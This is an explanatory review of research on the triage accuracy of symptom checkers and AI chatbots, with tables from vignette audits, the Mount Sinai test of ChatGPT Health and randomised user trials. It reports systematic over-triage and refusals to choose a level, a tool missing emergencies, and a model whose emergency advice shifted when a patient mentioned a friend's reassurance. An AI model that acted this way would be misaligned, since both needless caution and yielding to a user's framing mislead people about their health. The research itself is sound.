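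Kopka and colleagues collected two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. They drew posts at random and rejected those whose writers had already seen a doctor about the symptoms, relied on a photograph, or gave too little detail. They used quotas to match the types of symptoms people enter into symptom checkers. They reviewed 526 posts to get 45 vignettes, which they left almost unedited. Two physicians then agreed on the triage levels.

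The team tested 12 symptom checkers, five language models from 2023 and 198 laypeople on the new cases, and compared the results with those for the textbook vignettes from 2015. Each cell of the table shows accuracy on the textbook cases, then accuracy on the patients' own descriptions. The last row shows the overall score recalculated as if each level made up a third of the cases in both sets.

| Cases | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
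|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 54% → 75% | 67% → 50% | 68% → 79% |
| Non-emergency | 61% → 76% | 88% → 95% | 68% → 73% |
| Self-care | 32% → 47% | 19% → 6% | 47% → 35% |
| Overall, as published | 49% → 68% | 58% → 68% | 61% → 62% |
| Overall, equal thirds | 49% → 66% | 58% → 50% | 61% → 62% |

The language models score ten points higher on the new cases because of the mix of urgency levels in the set. The published accuracies imply that the set contains 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergency cases and 13 self-care cases. Always answering "see a doctor" would therefore score 67%, and the models, which had to choose one of three levels, nearly always gave that answer. If the three levels counted equally, the models would score lower on the new cases than on the old ones.

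The symptom checkers' gain remains after the recalculation, but the cases probably don't explain all of it. Two students entered each new vignette, and Kopka and colleagues counted the tool as correct if either student got the right answer. In the textbook tests, a single tester entered each case once. Those tests also dated from 2020 and the new ones from 2023 and 2024, so developers had time to change their products. The textbook figure of 49% comes from Schmieding's data, but Schmieding's own paper put the median tool at 55.8%, so the two teams may have counted differently.

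The laypeople's results don't depend on testers, because the participants read the vignettes themselves. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but they were better at recognising cases that needed a doctor and worse at recognising those that didn't. This may be because patients write about how much something hurts and how worried they are, most of which a textbook case leaves out. If this pattern holds for real decisions, people need more help deciding when to stay at home than spotting emergencies. Kopka and colleagues draw that conclusion, but two emergency cases are very weak evidence of how well people spot emergencies.

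The ranking of the tools changed as well. Drugs.com fell from first place to joint seventh, while NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first. None of the four best tools on the textbook cases was among the top five on the new ones. Some of this is surely chance, since many scores were close, but a health service that had picked a tool by the older ranking would have had little reason to trust its choice.

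RepVig makes the cases more realistic but less informative about safety. A random sample of everyday complaints contains few emergencies, and RepVig's two are too few to show how often a tool misses one. Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, later used statistical criteria to cut the set to 27 cases, and the version for symptom checkers kept only one of the two emergencies. Estimating safety requires a separate set with many emergencies, preferably including unusual ones.

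The new cases are also still written, so testers can't answer questions that the post doesn't cover. The physicians who set the triage levels saw only the posts, so nobody knows what was wrong with the people who wrote them.

### Patients who enter their own symptoms

Studies in which patients use the tools themselves avoid some of these problems, but few exist. In their systematic review, Kopka and colleagues found that only 3 of the 14 studies of symptom checkers let patients enter their own symptoms. In most of the studies that Wallace and colleagues reviewed, clinicians entered the symptoms, sometimes from real patients' records.

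For *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, Canadian researchers put tablets running their own prototype in the waiting rooms of two emergency departments and three family medicine centres. Anyone aged 16 or over with a new medical problem could use one. The patients didn't see the tool's advice, and their doctors didn't know who had taken part. Afterwards, two of the researchers read each doctor's diagnosis and treatment plan and decided where the patient should have gone, without knowing the tool's recommendation. They accepted either a hospital or a family doctor for urgent problems that did not threaten life or limb.

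| Result | Emergency departments (281 patients) | Family practices (300 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's advice correct | 61% | 85% |
| Patient's own choice correct | 32% | 83% |
| Emergencies recognised | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 |
| Urgent cases advised to stay at home | 8 | 1 |
| Unnecessarily advised to go to hospital | 27% | 7% |
| Score for always saying "see a family doctor" | 82% | 83% |

Overall, the tool was right for 73% of patients, and the patients themselves were right 58% of the time. It recognised all ten emergencies, which is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the nine in the emergency departments runs from 70% to 100%. The tool would have advised nine patients with urgent problems, 2% of all patients, to stay at home. Most of them had hand or foot injuries, such as broken fingers and toes. It would have given the same advice to another 23 patients who needed a routine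 appointment. If we include them, the under-triage rate is 5.5%.

The case-mix problem also appears with real patients, as the last row of the table shows. Sending all 581 patients to a family doctor would have been "correct" for 82% of them, compared with 73% for the tool, but would have missed all ten emergencies.

The comparison with patients is weaker than it looks, because nobody asked the patients how urgent they thought their problem was. The researchers treated where they found each patient as that patient's decision. The 32% is therefore the share of emergency department patients whose problem turned out to justify going to a hospital. People who had correctly decided to stay at home weren't in the waiting room, so they could not raise the patients' score.

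The reference answers also rely on hindsight. The researchers ignored the symptoms that brought the patient in and looked only at what the doctor found and did. Someone with frightening symptoms and a harmless cause would count as a case for home care or a routine appointment, although neither the patient nor the tool could have known the cause was harmless before the examination. The patient and the tool therefore both look more overcautious than they were.

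The researchers left out another 135 patients whose entries did not match the problem the doctor recorded. Some had probably tried the tablet out of curiosity. But leaving out mismatches may also remove people who described their problem badly, and one reason to study patients is to find out how often that happens.

*Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, a much smaller study, compared Ada with doctors who had the same information. Forty patients in a Rhode Island emergency department used Ada before a doctor saw them. Three emergency physicians later read what the patients had entered and gave their own diagnoses before seeing Ada's. The researchers could compare both with the department's diagnosis for 30 of the patients.

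Ada put a correct diagnosis first in 30% of these cases and in its top three in 63%. The physicians averaged 47% and 69%, though the difference in first diagnoses could be due to chance. In the Harvard group's 2016 comparison, physicians who read complete vignettes listed the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time. The patients and conditions differed, so the 47% and 72% aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the physicians' advantage in the 2016 comparison came from reading well-written cases.

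The physicians also judged Ada's triage advice for 37 patients. A majority fully agreed with it in 62% of cases and called it safe but too cautious in 24%. At least one physician judged the advice unsafe in eight cases (22%), at least two did in five cases (14%), and all three did in two cases (5%). As in the Imperial study, the tool's safety record depends heavily on which doctors researchers ask. The small sample adds more uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for 5 cases out of 37 runs from roughly 6% to 28%. Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024), in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, criticize earlier safety studies in general for their small samples.

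Results from other emergency departments vary about as much as audit results do. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, a review, reports that symptom checkers triaged between 45% and 75% of emergency department patients correctly and missed too many emergencies. It also describes a more recent hospital tool that recognised serious conditions more often than nurses using the Manchester Triage System, a standard method for ranking patients by urgency. However, the tool over-triaged more patients than the nurses did. So no simple correction turns an audit score into a score with patients. The Canadian tool's 73% is higher than most audit averages, but it comes from one prototype, tested with a generous rule for urgent cases in a waiting room with few emergencies.

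Waiting-room studies also leave out the sickest people. Patients who arrive by ambulance bypass the waiting room. The Canadian researchers note that people who felt very unwell were less likely to pick up a tablet, and the Rhode Island study excluded anyone the triage nurse considered critically ill. It also excluded injuries, which accounted for most of the Canadian tool's dangerous errors.

The larger gap is that everyone in these studies had already come for care. The Canadian researchers calculate that their tool would have reduced hospital visits by 55%, but this assumes that every patient would have followed advice that none of them saw. Such a study also can't show whether a tool keeps away people who ought to come. If an app had persuaded Marta to rest her leg at home, no researcher would have met her.

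## Audits of AI chatbots with written cases

Researchers audit AI chatbots much as they audit symptom checkers. But a chatbot has no menus or fixed questions, so they must also decide how to word each case, whether the chatbot may ask questions, and how to turn several paragraphs of advice into one triage level. The dispute over the best-known of these audits, which reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health under-triaged half of emergencies, is mainly about those decisions.

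The small 2023 study *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* tested symptom checkers and ChatGPT on 37 Rhode Island emergency department cases on which physicians had already judged Ada. The physicians considered the advice unsafe in 14% of cases for Ada, 19% for WebMD, 41% for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and 22% for ChatGPT with GPT-4. Of the 24 errors made by the two versions of ChatGPT, 23 were unsafe. Ada's errors were more often on the cautious side. Both versions of ChatGPT, now long out of date, were less cautious than the symptom checkers in the 2015 audit.

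### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT, open to a limited group of users. From 9 to 11 January, a team at the Mount Sinai health system in New York ran 960 test conversations with it. The product then ran on GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

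Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added test results, vital signs and examination findings. The team ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, and whether someone else had commented on the symptoms. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect on the advice, although there were too few errors to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

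Three of the authors set the reference answers from clinical guidelines, using four triage levels. Half of the vignettes were "clear", with one correct level, and half were "edge cases", with two acceptable neighbouring levels. A suspected clot in a deep vein, like Marta's, was an edge case.

Every prompt ended with a forced choice in which ChatGPT Health had to give an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter from A to D, and its confidence as a percentage. It also had to use only the information in the message and pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

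| Correct level (clear cases) | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergency cases in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged home-care cases in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), mostly by one level, and never sent these patients to an emergency department.

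ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% of the mild cases when the message included test results and 95% when it included only symptoms. For a man with a sore throat, its advice was to stay at home in all 16 variants that mentioned a negative strep test, but to see a doctor within two days in 13 of the 16 variants without the test. Most people at home have no such results, so the 95% is probably closer to the rate they would encounter.

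In the same study, the banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one vignette, about a man who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on his suicide risk. Both sets of variants used the same answer format, so the format can't explain the difference.

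### The four vignettes behind the 52%

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) told the public that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to be emergencies. Those cases describe only two patients. One is a 36-year-old man with asthma who has used his inhaler four times without relief. The other is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. All 64 responses to these cases came from two versions of each patient's story, with 16 variants of each version.

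Of the 33 errors, 28 involved the man with asthma. The other five involved the diabetic patient, when the message included his blood results. When it gave only his symptoms, ChatGPT Health advised him to go to the emergency department every time. Testing sixteen variants of one case can show how stable the advice is but reveals little about other illnesses, so the 51.6% does not estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

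The same paper gives evidence that the under-triage rate depends heavily on the choice of illnesses. In a supplementary test, Ramaswamy and colleagues entered four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis, and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the main test lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is the true rate for users, because the researchers did not choose the six illnesses to represent the emergencies that users bring.

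The asthma error is still worrying. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health wrote that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the tool got textbook emergencies right but had trouble when the urgency depended on how a condition would develop. His explanation is plausible, but two patients are too few to test it.

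### The dispute over the answer format

OpenAI objected to the test's design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test gave "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Digital Health Insights, the company's main argument was that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already answered this in their paper, arguing that real users leave things out, so a tool that fails with clean and complete information is unlikely to do better with messy messages. Their argument seems reasonable but assumes that the forced choice itself did no harm.

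Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney tested that assumption in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran two studies on models that were all available by about March 2026, but couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia.

The first study used 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models scored 63.6% with the forced format and 70.1% when they replied freely to messages written in a patient's style. The largest effect came from one asthma case, which the team ran 25 times per model in each format without changing the medical content. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

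| Model | Forced choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the five models therefore scored between 0% and 24% when they had to pick a letter and 100% when they could answer in their own words. An early version of the paper, which contained only this study, concluded that natural conversation fixes the models' triage. The authors have since withdrawn that general claim because their second study suggested the opposite.

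For the second study, they took the plain variant of each of the 60 original Mount Sinai vignettes, which has no comment from anyone else, and rewrote it as a patient might, without adding or removing facts. A second physician checked the rewrites. Six models then answered the original and rewritten cases, either with a letter or in free text. The table shows the share of answers within the acceptable range.

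| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's style | 84.4% | 78.7% |

This time, patient-style messages with free-text answers scored about three points lower than the original format. Patient-style messages with a forced letter answer scored highest. So neither natural wording nor a forced letter lowers scores by itself, and the overall differences are small.

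The differences are much larger for the four emergency vignettes. The next table counts the answers that recommended less than immediate emergency care. A range means that the two language models that judged the free-text answers disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, patient's style, free text | Six models, patient's style, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
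| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The same six models under-triage 17%, 21% or 50% of the emergencies, depending on how the researchers ask and how they score. The content of the free-text answers helps explain why that format does so badly. For the diabetic patient without blood results, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. The scale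 has no level for same-day care, so they put this answer under "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage fell into that category.

Such conditional answers were common. By a keyword count, in 60% of the 720 free-text answers and 34 of the 48 answers on the emergency vignettes, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. In addition, 37% of the free-text answers included at least one question for the patient. Forcing the chatbot to answer with a letter removes these conditions, and a judge who reads only the main recommendation ignores them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that both methods score the chatbot's first reply as if the conversation ended there.

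They also question the reference answers. The physician who checked a sample of the free-text answers didn't agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department immediately. If a same-day visit is acceptable for him, 28 of the original 33 errors become much less serious or disappear.

### Why ChatGPT Health could still have been unsafe

The replication greatly weakens the 52% as a measure of how often users with an emergency would get dangerous advice, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe. A comparison within the original format suggests it wasn't. On the two vignettes that included test results, ChatGPT Health made 18 errors in 32 answers, while the six other models made none in 24. The forced choice was the same for all of them, so it can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors.

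Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefer to compare the other models with ChatGPT Health's answers to the four plain variants, only one of which it under-triaged. But this comparison overstates ChatGPT Health's performance, because it recommended emergency care for the asthma patient without test results in only one of 16 variants, which happened to be the plain one.

The physician rated 20 of 23 sampled free-text answers as safe, but this was one doctor's judgment of a small sample that the team had picked for its difficult cases. A conditional answer protects the patient only if he checks his ketones, understands the result and seeks care. In experiments, people have often benefited less from a chatbot than its answers to written cases would suggest.

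*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, July 2026) offers an explanation of why ChatGPT Health did worse than other models. It reanalyses the Mount Sinai cases by splitting a triage decision into two parts, the model's estimate of how likely an emergency is and how likely an emergency has to be before the model sends the patient to hospital. The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, which has a competing health product.

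The second part depends on how bad each error is. If a missed emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the best policy is to refer whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1 ÷ (1 + R). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 17% if a missed emergency is five times as bad, and 9% if it is ten times as bad. If a model estimates a 20% chance that Marta needs emergency care, it should send her to hospital if a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, but not if the two are equally bad.

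Yamin and colleagues asked the models for the probability and the recommendation in separate conversations. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies in all their variants, and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies, with about 10% unnecessary referrals. But GPT-5-mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health, was also very good at ranking the cases from least to most urgent. When told in the prompt that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without more false alarms.

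This suggests that ChatGPT Health could spot these patients but that its threshold for recommending emergency care was too high. The threshold doesn't explain everything, since the product also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. Nobody outside OpenAI can investigate further, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions. The "emergencies" in this main analysis are still the same two patients.

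### The same cases in a tool for doctors

OpenEvidence is a chatbot for physicians that searches the medical literature before it answers. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it the same 960 prompts. Two members of the team had also worked on the Mount Sinai test.

OpenEvidence under-triaged emergencies in 12.5% of responses, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. All of OpenEvidence's under-triage came from the versions with symptoms only, where the rate was 25%. It did no better on mild cases, over-triaging 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home. In 65 of the 960 conversations it declined to choose a level, always for a mild or routine case with no test results. Jia and colleagues count these refusals separately. Refusing may be the honest response to a description with little detail, but it leaves the user without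 the advice they wanted.

The comparison again shows that the forced format doesn't make every system miss half of the emergencies. A doctors' tool may still not be safer for the public, because real patients would describe their cases less precisely than these prompts do.

### Reassurance from friends and relatives

People often mention what others think of their symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether such remarks affect a chatbot's advice by adding one to half of the variants, for example that a friend had said it was nothing serious. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the pull of an early opinion on later judgements.

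In the edge cases, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a comment (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%), so shifts were four times as common with a comment. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for the recommendation shifting more easily in some vignettes than in others.

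Some of the comments were false alarms rather than false reassurance, and only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. The paper's abstract describes the effect as family or friends playing symptoms down, and says that most shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts with a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. In the clear cases, comments had no significant effect. So other people's opinions could change ChatGPT Health's recommendation when two levels of urgency were both defensible, but this test gives little reason to think that a friend's reassurance would stop it from recommending emergency care in an obvious emergency.

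Claude Opus 4.6 was much more affected by reassuring comments. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes with symptoms only, it recommended emergency care in 13 of 16 responses without a comment and in 3 of 16 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 responses. OpenEvidence wasn't affected either (odds ratio 1.08, confidence interval 0.62 to 1.88). The effect of reassurance therefore seems to vary by model, so each model needs its own test.

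### Psychiatric emergencies

Only a few of the Mount Sinai vignettes concern mental health. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested that area separately in March 2026. The 15 models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all but one were released in roughly the preceding year. Three authors are Microsoft employees or contractors, and the company paid for the clinicians' ratings.

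The team defined 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect. GPT-5.4 wrote one vignette for each combination at each of four urgency levels, 112 in total, and a psychiatrist reviewed them all. Another model turned each vignette into a message from the patient or a relative. The messages had a median length of 564 words and contained everything needed to judge the urgency. The chatbots then chose one of the four levels for each message.

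The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by one level. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the errors clustered in particular cases and chatbots. In these cases the chatbots often identified that the person was deteriorating badly but assigned a lower level because there was no suicidal intent or violence. The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers (97%) recommended more urgent care than the reference answer. The chatbots over-triaged 54% of the routine cases and 80% of those that needed an assessment within a week. The models that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to over-triage the most, as one would expect if they differ mainly in their thresholds for recommending urgent care.

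The reference answers are less certain here than in the Mount Sinai test. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes independently, and any two of them chose the same level only 63% of the time. The chatbots' average accuracy was 53%, which is much closer to that level of agreement than to a perfect score. When at least three quarters of the clinicians rated a case as an emergency, the chatbots under-triaged it 8.1% of the time.

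Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the effect of the format in a second run, with a prompt that didn't mention triage levels and asked for one sentence on what to do and when. The chatbots recognised 96% of the emergencies, compared with 94% in the main test. Free text made much less difference than in the Australian study, probably because the long messages left the chatbots little to ask about and a single sentence left little room for conditional advice.

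### Whether the chatbot asks before it advises

Real users rarely send a 564-word message with every relevant fact. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests what chatbots do when the first message contains too little information. Its 500 cases are based on existing medical dialogues and patient questions, which GPT-5.5 rewrote to reveal information in stages. A patient might first mention stomach pain and a frequent need to urinate, and only then report blood in the urine and near-fainting. At each stage, the correct action is to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care.

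Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 269 such messages in free text. GPT-5.5 then classified each answer by its main action. When the models received only the patient's words, their accuracy ranged from 33% to 52%. A short instruction to be brief, safe and practical raised the range to 46–64%.

The models did worst when they should have asked a question. They asked one in only 19.0% of these cases without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent visit to a doctor instead. They were better at recognising urgent cases, but the models differed widely. The table shows the share of urgent cases, including those needing same-day care, in which each model failed to recommend urgent care.

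| Model | Patient's words only | With a short instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model | 86.3% | 56.9% |

Only 51 messages were urgent, so small gaps between models mean little. Hua and colleagues limited the length of the answers, which may have cut off useful advice in about 9% of them. A doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee, not experienced clinicians, reviewed the cases.

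The low figure for asking questions is compatible with the Australian finding that 37% of free-text answers contained one, because an answer can contain a question without having it as its main action. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. In May 2026, ChatGPT replied with advice to sit down, a long list of signs that would justify calling an ambulance, several harmless causes and, at the end, a few questions. Hua and colleagues see this as a failure, because a dizzy person may not find the next step in all that text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider similar answers a defensible start to a conversation. Which view is right depends on whether users read to the end, reply and act on the warning signs, which audits with written cases cannot show.

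### Newer models

OpenAI has replaced both the product and the model that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports on the company's own evaluation, in which physicians found fewer missed red flags in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than in answers from older models or other physicians. In July, OpenAI replaced the separate health space with a feature that works across all of ChatGPT. The feature uses GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users. Mount Sinai plans to test updated versions.

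The closest thing to an independent check is a study of breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health had done worst. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 patient questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026, using the public websites and letting the chatbots answer in free text. Respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and accepted a range of recommendations where more than one was reasonable.

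Fifty of the questions described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% represents four cases, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. That rate is far below 52%, but the cases, format and scoring changed along with the model, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is progress. When the researchers asked every question again about ten days later, ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent advice 94% of the time and Grok 4.1 85%.

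### The error pattern of the older symptom checkers

The table compares the chatbots with the two symptom checker audits that used the 2015 vignettes. The 2020 figures cover only tools that could recommend self-care.

| Tools | Under-triage of emergencies | Over-triage of the mildest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers, 2015 | 20% | 67% |
| Symptom checkers, 2020 | 43% | 54% |
| ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | 52% | 65% |
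| OpenEvidence, 2026 | 12.5% | 68% |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases, March 2026 | 5.5% | 54% |

The figures in the last column have hardly changed in more than ten years. Whatever the technology, the tools recommend professional care for more than half of the cases that could be managed at home. The excess caution was milder with ChatGPT Health, which recommended emergency care for none of its home-care cases, while the 2015 symptom checkers recommended it for 18% of self-care cases.

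Under-triage varies far more. ChatGPT Health has the worst result in the table, but its emergencies were harder than the symptom checkers' textbook cases, and it missed none of the four textbook emergencies in its own test. A fair comparison would give current chatbots and symptom checkers the same large set of emergencies, including ones like the asthma case, in which the patient can still talk in full sentences but may soon be unable to.

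## Randomised experiments on how people use the advice

Advice can only help people who would have decided worse without it. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, measured how well laypeople judge symptoms on their own and how much an internet search helps. In April 2019 they gave each of 5,000 American adults one of 48 short vignettes and asked them to imagine it described a close family member. The participants chose one of four triage levels, from letting the problem get better on its own to calling an ambulance, and named the three diagnoses they thought most likely. They then searched the internet however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

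The search helped slightly with diagnosis, raising the share of participants with the correct diagnosis among their three from 49.8% to 54.0%. Triage accuracy barely changed, at 74.5% before and 74.1% after. Levine and Mehrotra scored triage only on whether participants could tell cases that needed care within a day from those that could wait longer, so guessing would have scored 50%. That makes these scores hard to compare with the much lower 47% to 62% for laypeople in the 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues. The laypeople still had room to improve, since primary care physicians who read the same vignettes chose the right triage level 91% of the time.

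After searching, 87% of participants chose the same triage level as before. Of the rest, 329 switched from a right answer to a wrong one and 311 from a wrong answer to a right one, so triage accuracy didn't improve. Participants' anxiety and confidence didn't change either. This was a before-and-after survey in which everyone searched, so part of the small gain in diagnosis could come from having a second try.

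### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested chatbots instead of a search engine and added a control group. The team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024 through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online studies. They randomly assigned each participant to the control group or to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the NHS website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

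The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Each described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered. They chose one of five triage levels, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for every scenario. Four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one listed condition.

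Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition while chatting with a participant | Chose the right triage level, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

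On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right triage level in 56.3%. In each of the three groups of people who used the models, at most 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition and at most 44.2% gave the right triage level.

The control group did about as well on triage and better at identifying conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that up to 48% of its answers named one. It may have done better because the NHS website has a page for each condition, so anyone who finds the right page also finds the name.

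The triage result matters more for safety than the result on conditions. Someone who goes to the emergency department with the wrong illness in mind will still see a doctor, while someone who correctly suspects gallstones but stays at home may not. In the trial, the chatbots neither helped nor harmed triage. On their project page, Bean and colleagues go further and tell the public that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The result on conditions supports the claim about searches, but nothing in the trial supports the claim about judgement, because no group had to manage without any source.

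The models' own accuracy also helps explain the triage result. They chose the right level only 56% of the time, so they couldn't have improved their users' choices much, however clear the communication was. For Llama 3, the triage gap between the model alone and the people who used it was small enough to be due to chance. But the models alone did far better than their users at identifying conditions.

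### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later, either because the model asked or on their own, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

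Small omissions from a user's message can have large effects on the advice. Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is the typical sign of such a bleed, though Bean and colleagues present the case as opposite advice on nearly identical messages. The advice to lie down was still wrong, because the three shared symptoms together are alarming even without a sudden onset, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

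*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests of medical chatbots start from a complaint already put into words, so they don't test whether a chatbot can draw it out of the patient by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. A patient who puts her breathlessness down to being unfit might not mention it, so she would need a chatbot that asks about her breathing.

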